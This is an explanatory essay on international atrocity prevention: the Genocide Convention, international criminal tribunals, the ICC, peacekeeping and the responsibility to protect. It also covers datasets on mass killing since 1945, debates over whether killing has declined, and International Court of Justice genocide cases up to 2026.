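# Institutional Learning after Atrocities and the Record of Atrocity Prevention

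## What the prevention regimes are and how their effects can be judged

A mass atrocity is large-scale, deliberate violence against civilians. The term covers genocide, crimes against humanity, ethnic cleansing and the most serious war crimes. Since 1945 states have responded to several atrocities by building institutions to prevent the next one: a treaty against genocide, international criminal courts, peacekeeping missions with orders to protect civilians, and a political commitment known as the responsibility to protect (R2P). A prevention regime is a set of treaties, courts, doctrines and missions with this purpose. Scholars and diplomats disagree about whether these regimes have reduced killing, partly because nobody can observe how many massacres would have happened without them.

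### The institutions, from Nuremberg to the 2005 World Summit

In 1945 and 1946 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France tried the surviving leaders of Nazi Germany at Nuremberg. Proposals for an international criminal court date from the mid-nineteenth century. The encyclopedia entry *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* calls Nuremberg the first successful one, though it was an ad hoc body for one set of crimes. The victors occupied Germany and already held the defendants, so nobody could block an arrest. The Allies had the same advantage in occupied Japan, where a second tribunal began trying wartime leaders in Tokyo in 1946. The international courts founded since the 1990s have had to rely on governments to make arrests.

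The Nuremberg judges punished crimes against humanity only where they found a link to the war, so their verdict did not cover most of what the Nazi government had done to German Jews before September 1939. The lawyer Raphael Lemkin had first used the word "genocide" in a book of late 1944, according to Schabas's *Convention for the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide*. The United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (1948) made genocide a crime by treaty, in peace as well as in war. It defines genocide as any of five acts committed with intent to destroy, in whole or in part, a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, as such: killing members of the group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing conditions of life calculated to destroy the group physically, preventing births within it, and forcibly transferring its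 children to another group. Conspiracy, incitement, attempt and complicity are also punishable, and rulers are not exempt.

States that join the Convention undertake to prevent and punish genocide, but it gives them few means of doing either. Article VI leaves trials to the courts of the country where the killing took place, which the accused will often control, or to an international tribunal, which did not exist in 1948. Article VIII allows any party to call on United Nations organs to act, but does not require them to do so. Article IX lets one state take another to the International Court of Justice, though some states joined with a reservation that exempts them from this provision.

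During the wars in Yugoslavia, the UN Security Council created, by its own decision, the first international criminal court since the Nuremberg and Tokyo tribunals. Such a decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to the peace, the Council can bind every state. According to the record of the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (1993), the Council voted unanimously on 25 May 1993 to use that power to set up a tribunal for serious violations of humanitarian law in the former Yugoslavia since the start of 1991. In his report on the plan, the UN Secretary-General noted that the Council was not creating a worldwide criminal jurisdiction. The tribunal gave its last judgments in November 2017 and closed a month later,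 according to World History Commons.

A tribunal for Rwanda followed in November 1994. Rwanda's government had asked for it, according to the summary of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 955 (1994)* (1994). But in the vote on the UN Security Council's *Security council resolution 955 (1994)* (1994), thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained, and Rwanda, which held a Council seat that year, cast the only vote against. One of Rwanda's objections was that the tribunal could not impose the death penalty. Rwanda had no veto, so the tribunal went ahead.

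Each of these tribunals came after the killing had started and covered one region. The International Criminal Court (ICC) is permanent. States adopted its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, in July 1998, and the court began in July 2002, with no power over earlier crimes. Under the text published by the International Criminal Court (2021), a case can begin in three ways: a member state refers a situation to the prosecutor, the Security Council refers one under Chapter VII, or the prosecutor opens an investigation with the judges' permission. Unless the Council made the referral, the crime must have taken place on a member's territory or the suspect must be a member's national (a non-member can also accept jurisdiction for a particular crime). The court can therefore try a soldier from a non-member state for a crime committed in a member state.

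Many obstacles can stand in the way of an International Criminal Court case. A case is inadmissible while a national court is genuinely investigating or prosecuting it. The Security Council can suspend any investigation for twelve months at a time by passing a resolution, which no permanent member can do alone, but any one of them can veto a referral. The largest obstacle is arrest, because the court tries people in their presence and has no police. Its president, Tomoko Akane, reminded the UN General Assembly in late 2026 that warrants "cannot be executed without the cooperation of states", according to Yeni Safak's *ICC chief says US sanctions seek to 'obstruct course of justice'*. Reuters' *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026) reports that seven of the court's 125 members have started the year-long process of leaving. The United States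 never joined, and its sanctions on the whole court are due to take effect on 7 April 2027 (van den Berg, 2026, *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*).

Newspapers often confuse the ICC, which tries only individuals, with the International Court of Justice, which also sits in The Hague but judges states. The International Court of Justice can declare that a state has broken the Genocide Convention and order it to stop or to pay compensation, but a state that wants a judgment enforced has to turn to the Security Council, where the veto applies again. Both courts can take up the same events. After Myanmar's army drove the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh in 2017, The Gambia sued Myanmar before the International Court of Justice. The ICC's Bangladesh/Myanmar investigation, which Human Rights Watch (2026) lists as open, concerns the guilt of individuals.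 The ICC has jurisdiction even though Myanmar is not a member, because the deportations ended in Bangladesh, which is a member.

Peacekeeping changed between the founding of the tribunals and the opening of the ICC. UN missions of the early 1990s had stood by, or withdrawn, during the killings in Rwanda and Srebrenica. In October 1999 the UN Security Council sent a mission to Sierra Leone, the first major UN peacekeeping commitment in Africa since those in Rwanda and Somalia, as IPS News reported at the time. Paragraph 14 of *Security Council resolution 1270 (1999) on the situation in Sierra Leone* allowed its troops to take the necessary action to protect civilians "under imminent threat of physical violence", but only "within its capabilities and areas of deployment" and taking into account the responsibilities of Sierra Leone's government. The Council set a ceiling of 6,000 military personnel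 for the whole country. Such a mission depends on the Council to authorise it, on the host government to tolerate it, and on the governments that supply the soldiers to let them fight.

R2P came out of the same failures, and out of NATO's 1999 war over Kosovo, which many states condemned as an illegal use of force. In 2001 a commission set up by Canada proposed that a state's sovereignty includes a duty to protect its own population, and that other states have a residual duty when its government is unwilling or unable to do so. All heads of state and government accepted a version of this at the 2005 World Summit. The United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect* reproduces the two relevant paragraphs. In paragraph 138 each state accepts responsibility for protecting its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. In paragraph 139 states accept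 that they should help one another by peaceful means, and declare themselves "prepared to take collective action", through the Security Council and case by case, where peaceful means are inadequate and national authorities "manifestly fail". The paragraphs are a political commitment based on older legal duties. They created no new right to use force and did not change the Security Council veto.

### Four names for the crimes

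Genocide is the narrowest of the four categories because it requires genocidal intent, the aim to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. The killing of Rwanda's Tutsi in 1994 is an example. The Convention does not list political groups or social classes, so a government that kills even hundreds of thousands of its opponents has not necessarily committed genocide.

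Such a government has committed crimes against humanity. The Rome Statute defines these as acts such as murder, torture, rape or deportation committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians that follows the policy of a state or organisation. They do not require an armed conflict. ICC prosecutors have charged the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte with murder as a crime against humanity over the killing of alleged drug dealers and users. The Genocide Convention does not protect such people as a group. Duterte's trial is due to open on 30 November 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026).

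War crimes are serious violations of the rules of armed conflict, and a single act can qualify. The ICC has charged Vladimir Putin with war crimes over the deportation of children from occupied parts of Ukraine to Russia. The Genocide Convention also lists the forcible transfer of children among the acts that can constitute genocide, but prosecutors would have to prove that the aim was to destroy the group.

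Ethnic cleansing means driving a population out of an area by force or terror to make the area ethnically uniform, as Bosnian Serb forces did to Muslims in much of northern and eastern Bosnia in 1992. The 2005 commitment includes it, but the Rome Statute does not list it as a separate crime, so prosecutors charge it as deportation, forcible transfer or persecution.

### How an institution could reduce killing

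In the preamble of the Rome Statute, the signatory states say they are determined to end impunity "and thus to contribute to the prevention of such crimes". The usual reading of "thus" is deterrence, the idea that people refrain from a crime because they fear punishment. For deterrence to work, a commander has to know that the court exists, think his own arrest reasonably likely, and care more about avoiding prison than about whatever he expects to gain by killing. These conditions are hard to meet when he thinks he is fighting for his life.

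Courts might also prevent atrocities without deterring anyone. When judges publicly condemn an act, soldiers may become less willing to commit it and voters less willing to excuse it, which is called an expressive effect. An arrest also separates a perpetrator from his troops, which can save lives even if no threat would have deterred him. If only removal matters, killing should fall after arrests but not after warrants alone. If deterrence matters, killing should also fall among commanders whom no prosecutor has yet charged.

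Peacekeepers can physically protect civilians by standing between armed men and a village or by patrolling the road to it. Envoys can settle a dispute before anyone has decided on violence, but only if they have warning and a leader is still open to persuasion. Institutions can also make it embarrassing or expensive for a government to arm or finance a killer, which may lead that government to cut him off. This does not work against a perpetrator who needs no one's help.

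Some of these mechanisms can also have the opposite effect. A president who expects to be imprisoned in The Hague once he loses power has another reason to hold on to it. Whether a court reduces or increases atrocities overall, once such cases are counted, is an empirical question.

### Learning in three steps

Institutional learning is a change in rules or organisations made because of a past atrocity. People draw a lesson and then build an institution on it, but the learning succeeds only if behaviour later changes. The first two steps are easy to document through reports, resolutions, statutes and anniversaries, and they can happen without any change in behaviour.

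Bosnia is the clearest case. By May 1993 the Security Council had condemned ethnic cleansing, declared that those who ordered it would be held individually responsible, and set up a court to try them. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces carried out the massacre at Srebrenica, which was within the court's jurisdiction.

For the twentieth anniversary of R2P, the United Nations (2025) claimed "significant progress" on a page that cites a deeper understanding of risk factors and warning signs, more capacity for early response, and stronger accountability. These are lessons and institutions, which are early steps towards prevention and are easily mistaken for its result. The page also describes prevention efforts as more effective, but it gives no figure for lives saved and acknowledges that atrocity crimes "continue to inflict devastating and lasting harm". Both the progress and the harm can be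 real, because prevention may have improved while the dangers grew faster, or it may have improved only on paper. The page doesn't include the evidence needed to tell which.

### What would have happened anyway

The Yugoslavia tribunal did not prevent the Srebrenica massacre, but it may have deterred others like it. To measure an institution's effect, researchers have to compare what happened with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had the institution not existed or not acted. They can never observe the counterfactual, so they use other countries, or the same country at an earlier date, as a substitute. Both substitutes mislead if the institution chose its cases for a reason connected with violence, a distortion called a selection effect.

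Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty countries are at war and a court opens cases in the five where killing is worst, but has no effect. In the year before, those five lost an average of 2,000 civilians each and the other fifteen lost 100. The following year the average in the five falls to 1,200, because exceptionally bad years are usually followed by more ordinary ones, while the fifteen stay at 100. Two analysts could draw opposite conclusions from these data and both be wrong. One who compares the two groups of countries after the court steps in will find that those with a court case are twelve times as deadly, and may conclude that prosecution provokes killing. Another who compares the five countries before and after will find an average of 800 fewer deaths in each, and may conclude that prosecution works.

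The comparison between countries breaks down like this:

observed gap = effect of the court + gap that would have existed anyway

In the example, the observed gap of 1,100 deaths is the sum of an effect of 0 and a prior gap of 1,100. But the figures would fit equally well if 2,200 people in each of the five countries would have died without the court. The effect would then be −1,000, or a thousand lives saved per country, and the prior gap would be 2,100. Only outside information about the likely course of those wars can show which explanation is correct.

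Comparing ICC members with non-members raises a similar difficulty. A government that does not intend to kill civilians gives up little by joining, so members may be more peaceful for reasons that predate the court. The seven states now leaving are Niger, Burkina Faso, Mali, Venezuela, Chad, Naoero (formerly Nauru) and Tajikistan, according to Human Rights Watch. If countries that leave are more violent on average than those that stay, the remaining members will look safer as a group even though the departures saved no lives.

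Researchers can partly correct for this problem by comparing countries with similar histories of violence, or by checking whether killing changes just when a warrant or a battalion arrives for reasons unrelated to the fighting. The kinds of evidence differ in how exposed they are to the problem and in what they can show. Counts of killings can show whether the world has become more or less deadly for civilians, but not why. Court judgments can establish that a crime took place and who was responsible, usually many years afterwards. Statistical studies can show whether killing tends to be lower where prosecutors or peacekeepers have been active, but they are only as good as their handling of selection. Case histories can show whether a particular leader changed course, and sometimes whether he was considering a court or an ally when he did. Field experiments, in which villages are chosen at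 random to receive a programme, come closest to proving cause, but they only work for programmes small enough to assign by lottery, which rules out international tribunals. Comparisons of which governments escape international action can show how much depends on being a protected client, meaning a government that a more powerful ally shields from such action.

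## Counts of mass killing since 1945

Whether mass killing has declined since 1945 depends on whether researchers count episodes, deaths, or deaths as a share of the world's population. Fewer genocides have been under way at any one time since the 1990s than in the 1970s and 1980s. But governments and armed groups deliberately killed more civilians in 2025 than in any year since 1994.

### What the datasets include

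The political scientist Barbara Harff compiled the list of genocides that most statistical studies use, and the Political Instability Task Force, a research group with US government funding, maintained it. The list also covers what Harff calls politicide, the killing of people because of their political opposition, which the Genocide Convention leaves out. Marshall, Gurr and Harff (2019), in *PITF*, count 45 episodes between 1955 and 2018. Adding up the calendar years of each episode gives 289, so four or five episodes were under way in an average year.

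An episode belongs on this list only if a government, or either side in a civil war, meant to destroy a group at least in part. Intent is hard to observe, so the task force infers it from sustained killing that destroys a "substantial portion" of the group, according to *Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset* (Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2020). The rule excludes attempts that somebody stopped early, and Butcher and colleagues suggest East Timor in 1999 and Libya and Ivory Coast in 2011 as possible examples. This is a serious gap for anyone studying prevention, because the data don't distinguish cases where outsiders averted a genocide from cases where nobody planned one.

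Butcher and colleagues use a lower threshold in their dataset. They include any case in which an organised armed force kills at least 25 noncombatants from a political, ethnic or religious group in a year, intending to destroy the group or make its members fear for its survival. They found 201 such episodes from 1946 to 2017, and researchers at the Australian National University have since extended the data to 2022. Comparing the two lists could help to show whether prevention works. If episodes continued at the old rate but fewer grew into genocides, something was probably stopping them from escalating, whereas a fall in both would suggest that fewer leaders were starting such killings.

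The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), at Uppsala University in Sweden, records one-sided violence. *UCDP One-sided Violence Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) defines this as the use of armed force against civilians by a government or a formally organised group, with at least 25 deaths in a year. The definition does not require intent to destroy a group, and it covers a great deal of repression and terrorism. Butcher and colleagues found that only 28% of the Uppsala cases met their definition of targeted mass killing.

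| Dataset | Years | Minimum deaths | Aim required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genocide and politicide (Marshall and colleagues) | 1955–2018 | No fixed number, but a substantial part of the group | To destroy a group, at least in part |
| Targeted mass killing (Butcher and colleagues) | 1946–2022 | 25 a year | To destroy a group or make it fear for its survival |
| One-sided violence (Pettersson) | 1989–2025 | 25 a year for each perpetrator | To kill civilians |

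The Uppsala researchers' category of one-sided violence also excludes people whom a government kills in its own prisons, including the thousands of detainees who died in Syrian jails after 2011, and civilians who die in crossfire or bombardment. When a state is one of the warring parties, the researchers count deaths from crossfire and bombardment as battle-related deaths, a separate category that includes soldiers. *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (Bartlett, 2026) reports 14,400 deaths in the Israel–Hamas war in 2025 and lists it among the conflicts in which a state is fighting. Neither category therefore gives the number of civilians who died in a year's wars, and adding the two would count soldiers as well.

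Counting episodes instead of deaths hides the months in which killing was worst. Another dataset, on mass killing by states, includes any episode in which a state deliberately kills at least 1,000 civilians from one group. Butcher and colleagues point out that some of its entries last for decades, such as South Africa from 1976 to 1994 and Iran from 1979 to 2010.

### From the Cold War to 2025

The largest massacres since 1945 took place during the Cold War. In 1965 and 1966 the Indonesian army and allied militias killed perhaps half a million suspected communists. Estimates of deaths in the Pakistani army's 1971 campaign in what is now Bangladesh range from 300,000 to 3 million. Some 1.5 to 2 million Cambodians died from execution, hunger and overwork under the Khmer Rouge between 1975 and 1979. Harff lists roughly ten episodes under way in 1978 and again in 1988, about twice the long-run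 average.

The peak in deaths moves if famine counts as killing. Tens of millions of people starved in China between 1959 and 1961 because of the policies of Mao's government. The political scientist R. J. Rummel, who tried to count all the deaths governments were responsible for, at first left the famine out because he did not think Mao had intended it. In 2005 he changed his mind and added 38 million deaths. With those deaths included, the toll in the years around 1960 is far higher than in any later decade.

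The Uppsala figures on one-sided violence start only in 1989, and the 1994 genocide in Rwanda dominates them. Our World in Data's *Millions have died in conflicts since the Cold War* (2024), which draws on these figures, gives 4.2 million deaths in armed conflict from 1989 to 2025, about 1.3 million of them from one-sided violence. Some 800,000 people died in Rwanda, nearly all in the genocide, which lasted about a hundred days. It killed more civilians than all other one-sided violence in the world over the whole period. Yet some well-known series show no jump in 1994, as Our World in Data's *Counting world conflict deaths* notes, and a count limited to battle deaths leaves out the genocide.

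After 1994 the worst killing moved to what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. *Trends in One-sided Violence by Non-state Actors* (Eck and Hultman, 2016) covers killings by rebels and militias from 1989 to 2014 and records 35,273 deaths in 1996. The ADFL, a rebel alliance that first appeared in the data that year, was responsible for 30,110 of them. The annual figure was below 2,000 by 2011, then rose to 11,400 in 2014, when Islamic State and Boko Haram were at their most violent up to then. Eck and Hultman found no clear trend over the whole period.

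Total deaths in organised violence, which include battle deaths, followed a similar course until the end of the 2010s. They declined into the 2000s, rose with the war in Syria, and fell to almost 75,600 in 2019, the lowest since 2011 (Pettersson and Öberg 2020, *Organized violence, 1989–2019*). They rose again with the wars in Ethiopia and Ukraine. *Organized Violence 1989–2023, and the Prevalence of Organized Crime Groups*, by Davies, Engström and colleagues, gives 310,000 deaths for 2022 and 154,000 for 2023.

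Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) gives about 244,600 deaths for 2025. The total for 2022 was higher, and Uppsala University ranks 2025 second, although Bartlett calls the 2025 figure the highest since 1994. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, a yearly overview from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), breaks the figure down into about 153,000 battle deaths, 14,500 deaths in fighting between non-state groups, and 76,500 deaths from one-sided violence. Deaths from one-sided violence were the highest since 1994. According to *Conflict Trends*, there had been 14,200 in 2024, so they rose by 62,300. Total deaths rose by less, from 187,000 to 244,600, so without the increase in one-sided violence, 2025 would have been slightly less deadly than 2024.

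Most of the increase came from El Fasher, a city in Darfur. The Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group at war with the Sudanese army, captured it in October 2025 and killed tens of thousands of civilians there, PRIO reports. By Rustad's figures, governments accounted for almost 5,900 of the year's 76,500 deaths, leaving about 70,600 for non-state groups, twice what Eck and Hultman found for 1996. One-sided violence had also spread, with a record 55 governments and groups carrying it out.

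All these numbers are rough. ACLED, another organisation that tracks conflict, attributed just over 4,200 civilian deaths to the Rapid Support Forces in the first eleven months of 2025, and calls that a likely undercount. The Uppsala researchers generally take the lower figure when they cannot tell which of two sources is more reliable. They also revise their totals, and have raised the one for 2024 from almost 160,000 deaths to 187,000. Eck and Hultman also warn that reporting has improved since 1989, so researchers now miss fewer killings in remote places. Better reporting may account for some of the apparent rise since the 2000s, though it can hardly explain a fivefold increase in a single year.

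### Pinker's case for decline and the reply from heavy tails

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case for decline in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), arguing that violence of almost every kind, including genocide, has fallen over the long run. By his account, the rate of death from genocide was highest in the 1940s, had lower peaks in the 1960s and 1970s, and was low after the Cold War except in 1994. He named causes including stronger states, trade, wider sympathy for strangers and the decline of utopian ideologies that justify wiping out whole classes of people.

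Pinker measured deaths against world population, which makes recent years look better. The Rwandan genocide killed about 14 of every 100,000 people then alive in the world, while one-sided violence in 2025 killed just under 1 in every 100,000. A rate is the right measure of the danger to an average person but a poor measure of total harm, because it falls as the population grows even if the number of people killed stays the same.

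Pinker's critics mostly accept his figures but dispute what anyone can infer from them. War deaths have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few extreme events account for most of the total, so averages and trends are unstable. In *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016), the statistician Pasquale Cirillo and the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb examined some two thousand years of armed conflict. They concluded that the true average death toll is probably at least three times the average in the historical record, because the worst events are too rare to appear reliably in any sample. Wars on the scale of the world wars, adjusted for population, are so rare that seventy years without one is weak evidence of change.

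How a single event can create a trend is easy to show with simplified Uppsala figures. Suppose that one-sided violence killed 12,000 people in every year from 1989 to 2025, except for 800,000 in 1994 and 76,500 in 2025. (The real average for the other years is close to 12,000.) The straight line that best fits these numbers falls by about 2,150 deaths a year, although nothing in the ordinary years has changed. If the series starts in 1995 instead, the line rises by about 390 a year. Each unusual year shifts the slope by this amount:

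shift in slope = excess deaths × (year − middle year) ÷ sum of squared distances from the middle year

The middle year is 2007, and the sum of the squared distances from it is 4,218. For 1994 the shift in the slope is 788,000 × (−13) ÷ 4,218, or about −2,430 deaths a year. For 2025 it is 64,500 × 18 ÷ 4,218, or about +275. The apparent decline comes entirely from the early date of the Rwandan genocide. Had it happened in 2007, it would not have affected the slope, and in 2020 it would have produced a steep rise.

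In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars*, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset (2018) analyzed the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. In his data, a war ten times as deadly as another is only about three and a half times as rare. He simulated histories in which the risk of war never changes and found that lulls like the one after 1945 occur often. He calculated that the postwar peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become a statistically significant trend.

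Clauset studied battle deaths in wars between states, so his number does not apply to genocide. Killings on the scale of those in Indonesia, Bangladesh, Cambodia and Rwanda have occurred about once every twenty years since 1945. If they occur at random at that rate, a rough calculation puts the chance of none in the 31 years from 1995 to 2025 at e^(−31/20), or 21%. The chance of none falls to 5% only after sixty years, which is still shorter than Clauset's figure for wars.

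Smaller atrocities are frequent enough to show a change sooner. In *How very massive atrocities end*, Conley and Hazlett (2021) found 43 since 1945 with at least 50,000 civilian deaths each, or about six a decade. If that rate held steady and atrocities were independent of one another, the probability of one or none in a decade would be below 2%. Atrocities cluster because one war leads to another, which weakens the test. Even so, the fall in the number of episodes on Harff's list is better evidence for Pinker's argument than any graph of deaths. Pinker never claimed that a catastrophic war had become impossible, and he discussed heavy tails in his book. But Cirillo, Taleb and Clauset do undermine any confidence that the low death tolls after 1994 reflected a permanent change.

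### Why killing fell after the Cold War

If the number of episodes did fall, the prevention regimes are one possible cause among several, but their dates suggest that they did not start the decline. Most of the episodes on Harff's list that were under way in 1988 had ended by 1992, including those in El Salvador, Afghanistan, Somalia and Iraq. The Yugoslavia tribunal was created in 1993. Peacekeepers received their first explicit order to protect civilians in 1999, and the ICC followed in 2002 and R2P in 2005. Only the Genocide Convention was in place before the decline, and it had been in force throughout the peaks of the 1970s and 1980s.

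The end of Cold War sponsorship fits the dates much better. Washington and Moscow had armed governments and rebels that killed civilians on a large scale, and around 1990 both lost most of their reasons to continue. The Afghan government fell in April 1992, within months of the end of Soviet aid. But losing a sponsor can also set off killing. Mobutu Sese Seko, the ruler of Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), lost most of his Western support in the early 1990s, and the weakness of his state helped the ADFL rebels advance across the country and carry out the massacres of 1996. The end of sponsorship probably explains why several long wars stopped, and may explain why a few new ones began.

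Revolutionary communism declined earlier. Mao died in 1976, and Vietnam's army drove the Khmer Rouge from power in January 1979. Since then no government has killed its own people on the scale of either regime, which suggests that ideology explains the disappearance of the largest episodes better than it explains the fall in the number of episodes around 1990. Harff's *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003) supports a role for ideology. She compared countries in upheaval that went on to genocide or politicide with others that did not, and identified six preconditions: severe upheaval, an earlier genocide, a ruling elite with an ideology that excludes part of the population, a ruling elite from an ethnic minority, autocracy, and little foreign trade. Her model correctly classified 74% of the episodes that began between 1955 and the late 1990s, but she already knew these cases, and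 classifying known cases is easier than forecasting. Exclusionary ideologies also outlived communism. The organisers of Rwanda's genocide were ethnic nationalists, and Islamic State killed in the name of religion.

Autocracy is also on Harff's list, and *Political violence in democracies* (2025) notes that democracies generally have less political violence. Democracy spread from the mid-1970s and fastest around 1990, so the timing roughly fits. But the transition to democracy can be dangerous. In Burundi, army officers murdered the first democratically elected president in October 1993, three months after he took office, and mass killing followed. The Rwandan government was under pressure to share power when extremists within it began the genocide. The spread of democracy may therefore have lowered the risk in the long run while raising it in some countries during the years when the total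 was supposed to be falling.

The counts of mass killing have risen and fallen most closely with the number of civil wars. Wars were numerous in the early 1990s and became rarer afterwards. In 2025 Uppsala University recorded 13 conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths, the most since 1992. But explaining the decline in killing by fewer civil wars mostly leaves open why wars became rarer. Part of the reason is the end of sponsorship, and part may be mediation and UN peacekeeping, so this explanation may implicitly give the prevention regimes some of the credit.

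The case that the prevention regimes worked is strongest for the decade or so after 1999, when the courts and the new peacekeeping mandates were operating and killing stayed low. But an atrocity can end for other reasons. In 37% of Conley and Hazlett's cases, the killing ended because the perpetrators had achieved their goals, and in another 26% an armed force drove them from power. Rebels ended the Rwandan genocide this way, after most UN troops had left.

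The 2020s are a harder test because violence rose while all of these institutions were in place. The Security Council had referred Darfur to the ICC in 2005, twenty years before the massacre at El Fasher. The Uppsala researchers connect the growing number of wars with a weakening of the international order that the United States built after 1945. When Bartlett asked about the Trump administration's policies, the co-author Therése Pettersson replied that the data could not establish a direct causal link and that the rise had begun earlier. The data cannot establish the institutions' effect either. If courts and peacekeepers had saved a thousand civilians in each of twenty wars in 2025, those 20,000 lives would be hard to see in a series that rose by 62,300 in a single year.

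## The Genocide Convention in court, 1948 to 2026

The Genocide Convention was in force both while mass killing rose and while it fell, so the counts cannot show what it contributed. Its history in court gives more direct evidence. The International Court of Justice has given final judgments on three claims by one state that another committed genocide. It held in 2007 and 2015 that Serbia had not committed genocide, and in November 2026 that Myanmar had.

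### A treaty that states rarely used

Article I of the Convention commits its members to prevent and punish genocide, and Article V requires them to pass the laws needed to apply the treaty, including effective penalties. Members can sue one another under Article IX. The text does not define what a government must do to prevent genocide, or how far it must go when the killers are in another country.

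When the UN General Assembly first condemned genocide, in 1946, it included the destruction of political groups. The diplomats who drafted the Convention kept political groups in until the last weeks of 1948, then removed them to win over the Soviet Union and other governments that did not want outsiders judging how they treated rebels and opponents. The drafters also rejected a ban on cultural genocide, meaning the suppression of a group's language, religion or institutions without killing its members. Unlike several later human rights treaties, the Convention did not set up a body to inspect members or hear complaints.

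Pakistan was the only state to sue under the Convention before 1993. In May 1973 it asked the court to prevent India from handing over 195 captured Pakistanis to Bangladesh, which planned to try them for genocide. Pakistan dropped the case that December, and the men went home without being tried. Nobody sued Cambodia over the Khmer Rouge, though Cambodia had joined the Convention in 1950 and accepted Article IX. Most of the victims belonged to the same ethnic group as their killers, so lawyers doubted that the Convention covered them. It did cover the Cham Muslims and ethnic Vietnamese, but few governments wanted to sue on their behalf.

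Many governments had also made sure that other states could not sue them. The Soviet Union and its allies rejected Article IX when they joined. The United States joined only in 1988, and it too refused to let other states sue it without its consent. The Free Press Journal's *The International Court Of Justice's Verdict On The Rohingya Genocide* suggests that it may have waited so long because it feared claims by Native and Black Americans. Such exemptions still block cases. In 2025 Sudan accused the United Arab Emirates of complicity in genocide in Darfur by arming the Rapid Support Forces, which the Emirates denied doing. The court dismissed the case that May because the Emirates had opted out of Article IX. Less than six months later the Rapid Support Forces captured El Fasher.

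### Serbia and the duty to prevent

Bosnia sued Yugoslavia, whose legal successor is Serbia, in March 1993, a year into the Bosnian war. Within weeks the court ordered Yugoslavia to take "all measures within its power" to prevent genocide, according to Stabroek News' *Halting genocide in Myanmar* (2020). Bosnian Serb forces killed some 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995. The court gave its final ruling in February 2007.

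The judges agreed that Srebrenica was genocide. Elsewhere in Bosnia, including in the detention camps of 1992, they found killing on a massive scale but no conclusive proof that the killers meant to destroy the Muslims as a group. To hold Serbia responsible for the massacre itself, they needed proof that the Bosnian Serb army was in effect an arm of the Serbian state, or had acted on Belgrade's instructions or under its effective control. Belgrade had armed that army and paid many of its officers, but the judges saw no evidence that Belgrade had ordered the killings. They also rejected the charge of complicity, because the Bosnian Serb command had decided on the massacre only shortly beforehand and nobody had proved that Belgrade knew of the plan while it was still sending help.

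The judges found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide. They held that this duty depends on a state's capacity to influence the people likely to commit genocide, which varies with its distance from the events and its political, military and financial ties to those people. The duty begins when a government learns of a serious risk, or should have learned of it. The government must then do what it reasonably can, but need not succeed. No other state had as much influence over the Bosnian Serbs as Serbia. Its leaders knew of the hatred around Srebrenica but could not show that they had tried to restrain their allies. The judges also held Serbia responsible for failing to help the Yugoslavia tribunal punish the killers, as the law firm Akin notes in *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026). Serbia had not handed over Ratko Mladić, the Bosnian Serb commander.

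A state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide actually follows, so a government that ignores a warning has done nothing unlawful if no genocide occurs. Bosnia also received no compensation for the deaths, because the judges, like the statisticians, could not determine whether the massacre would have been averted if Serbia had tried to stop it.

Croatia's case failed because it did not prove genocidal intent. Croatia sued in 1999 over killings by Yugoslav and Serb forces from 1991 onwards, the most notorious of them at Vukovar, and Serbia replied with a claim over the Croatian offensive of 1995. In 2015 the court found that both sides had killed members of the other group, but dismissed both claims. The judges required "fully conclusive" evidence, and would infer an intent to destroy a group from a pattern of conduct only if no other inference was reasonable. In Croatia's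 case, they thought it reasonable to infer that Serb forces had wanted to drive the Croats out. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) describes these tests as designed to make findings of genocide rare. Under them, a state could effectively defend itself against a charge of genocide by arguing that its army had only meant to expel people, which is a crime against humanity but outside what the court can judge under the Convention.

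### Pending cases against Russia and Israel

Russia justified its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 partly by alleging genocide against Russian speakers in the Donbas region. Ukraine sued within days, asking the court to find the allegation false and the invasion unlawful. On 16 March the court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations. The Kremlin's spokesman replied the next day that Russia could not take the order into account, and the war went on. In February 2024 the judges decided that the Convention gave them no power to rule on the invasion. They agreed to hear only Ukraine's request for a declaration that it had not committed genocide in the Donbas.

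The order to Russia imposed provisional measures, which are binding interim orders that the court can give before it decides a case. A state that asks for them must show that the court appears to have jurisdiction, that the rights it claims are plausible, and that those rights face a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm. It does not have to prove genocide, so the judges can act within weeks, but an order is not a finding that genocide is taking place.

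On 29 December 2023, South Africa sued Israel over the war in Gaza, as JNS's *World Court rules Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya* reports. Israel denies genocide and argues that its campaign targeted Hamas after the attack of 7 October. On 26 January 2024, the court ordered Israel to do everything in its power to prevent acts of genocide, to punish incitement, and to let humanitarian aid into Gaza. In March it added an order on food and other supplies. In May it ordered Israel to halt any offensive in Rafah, in southern Gaza, that could create conditions capable of destroying the Palestinians there as a group. Israel continued its offensive, maintaining that it did not fit this description.

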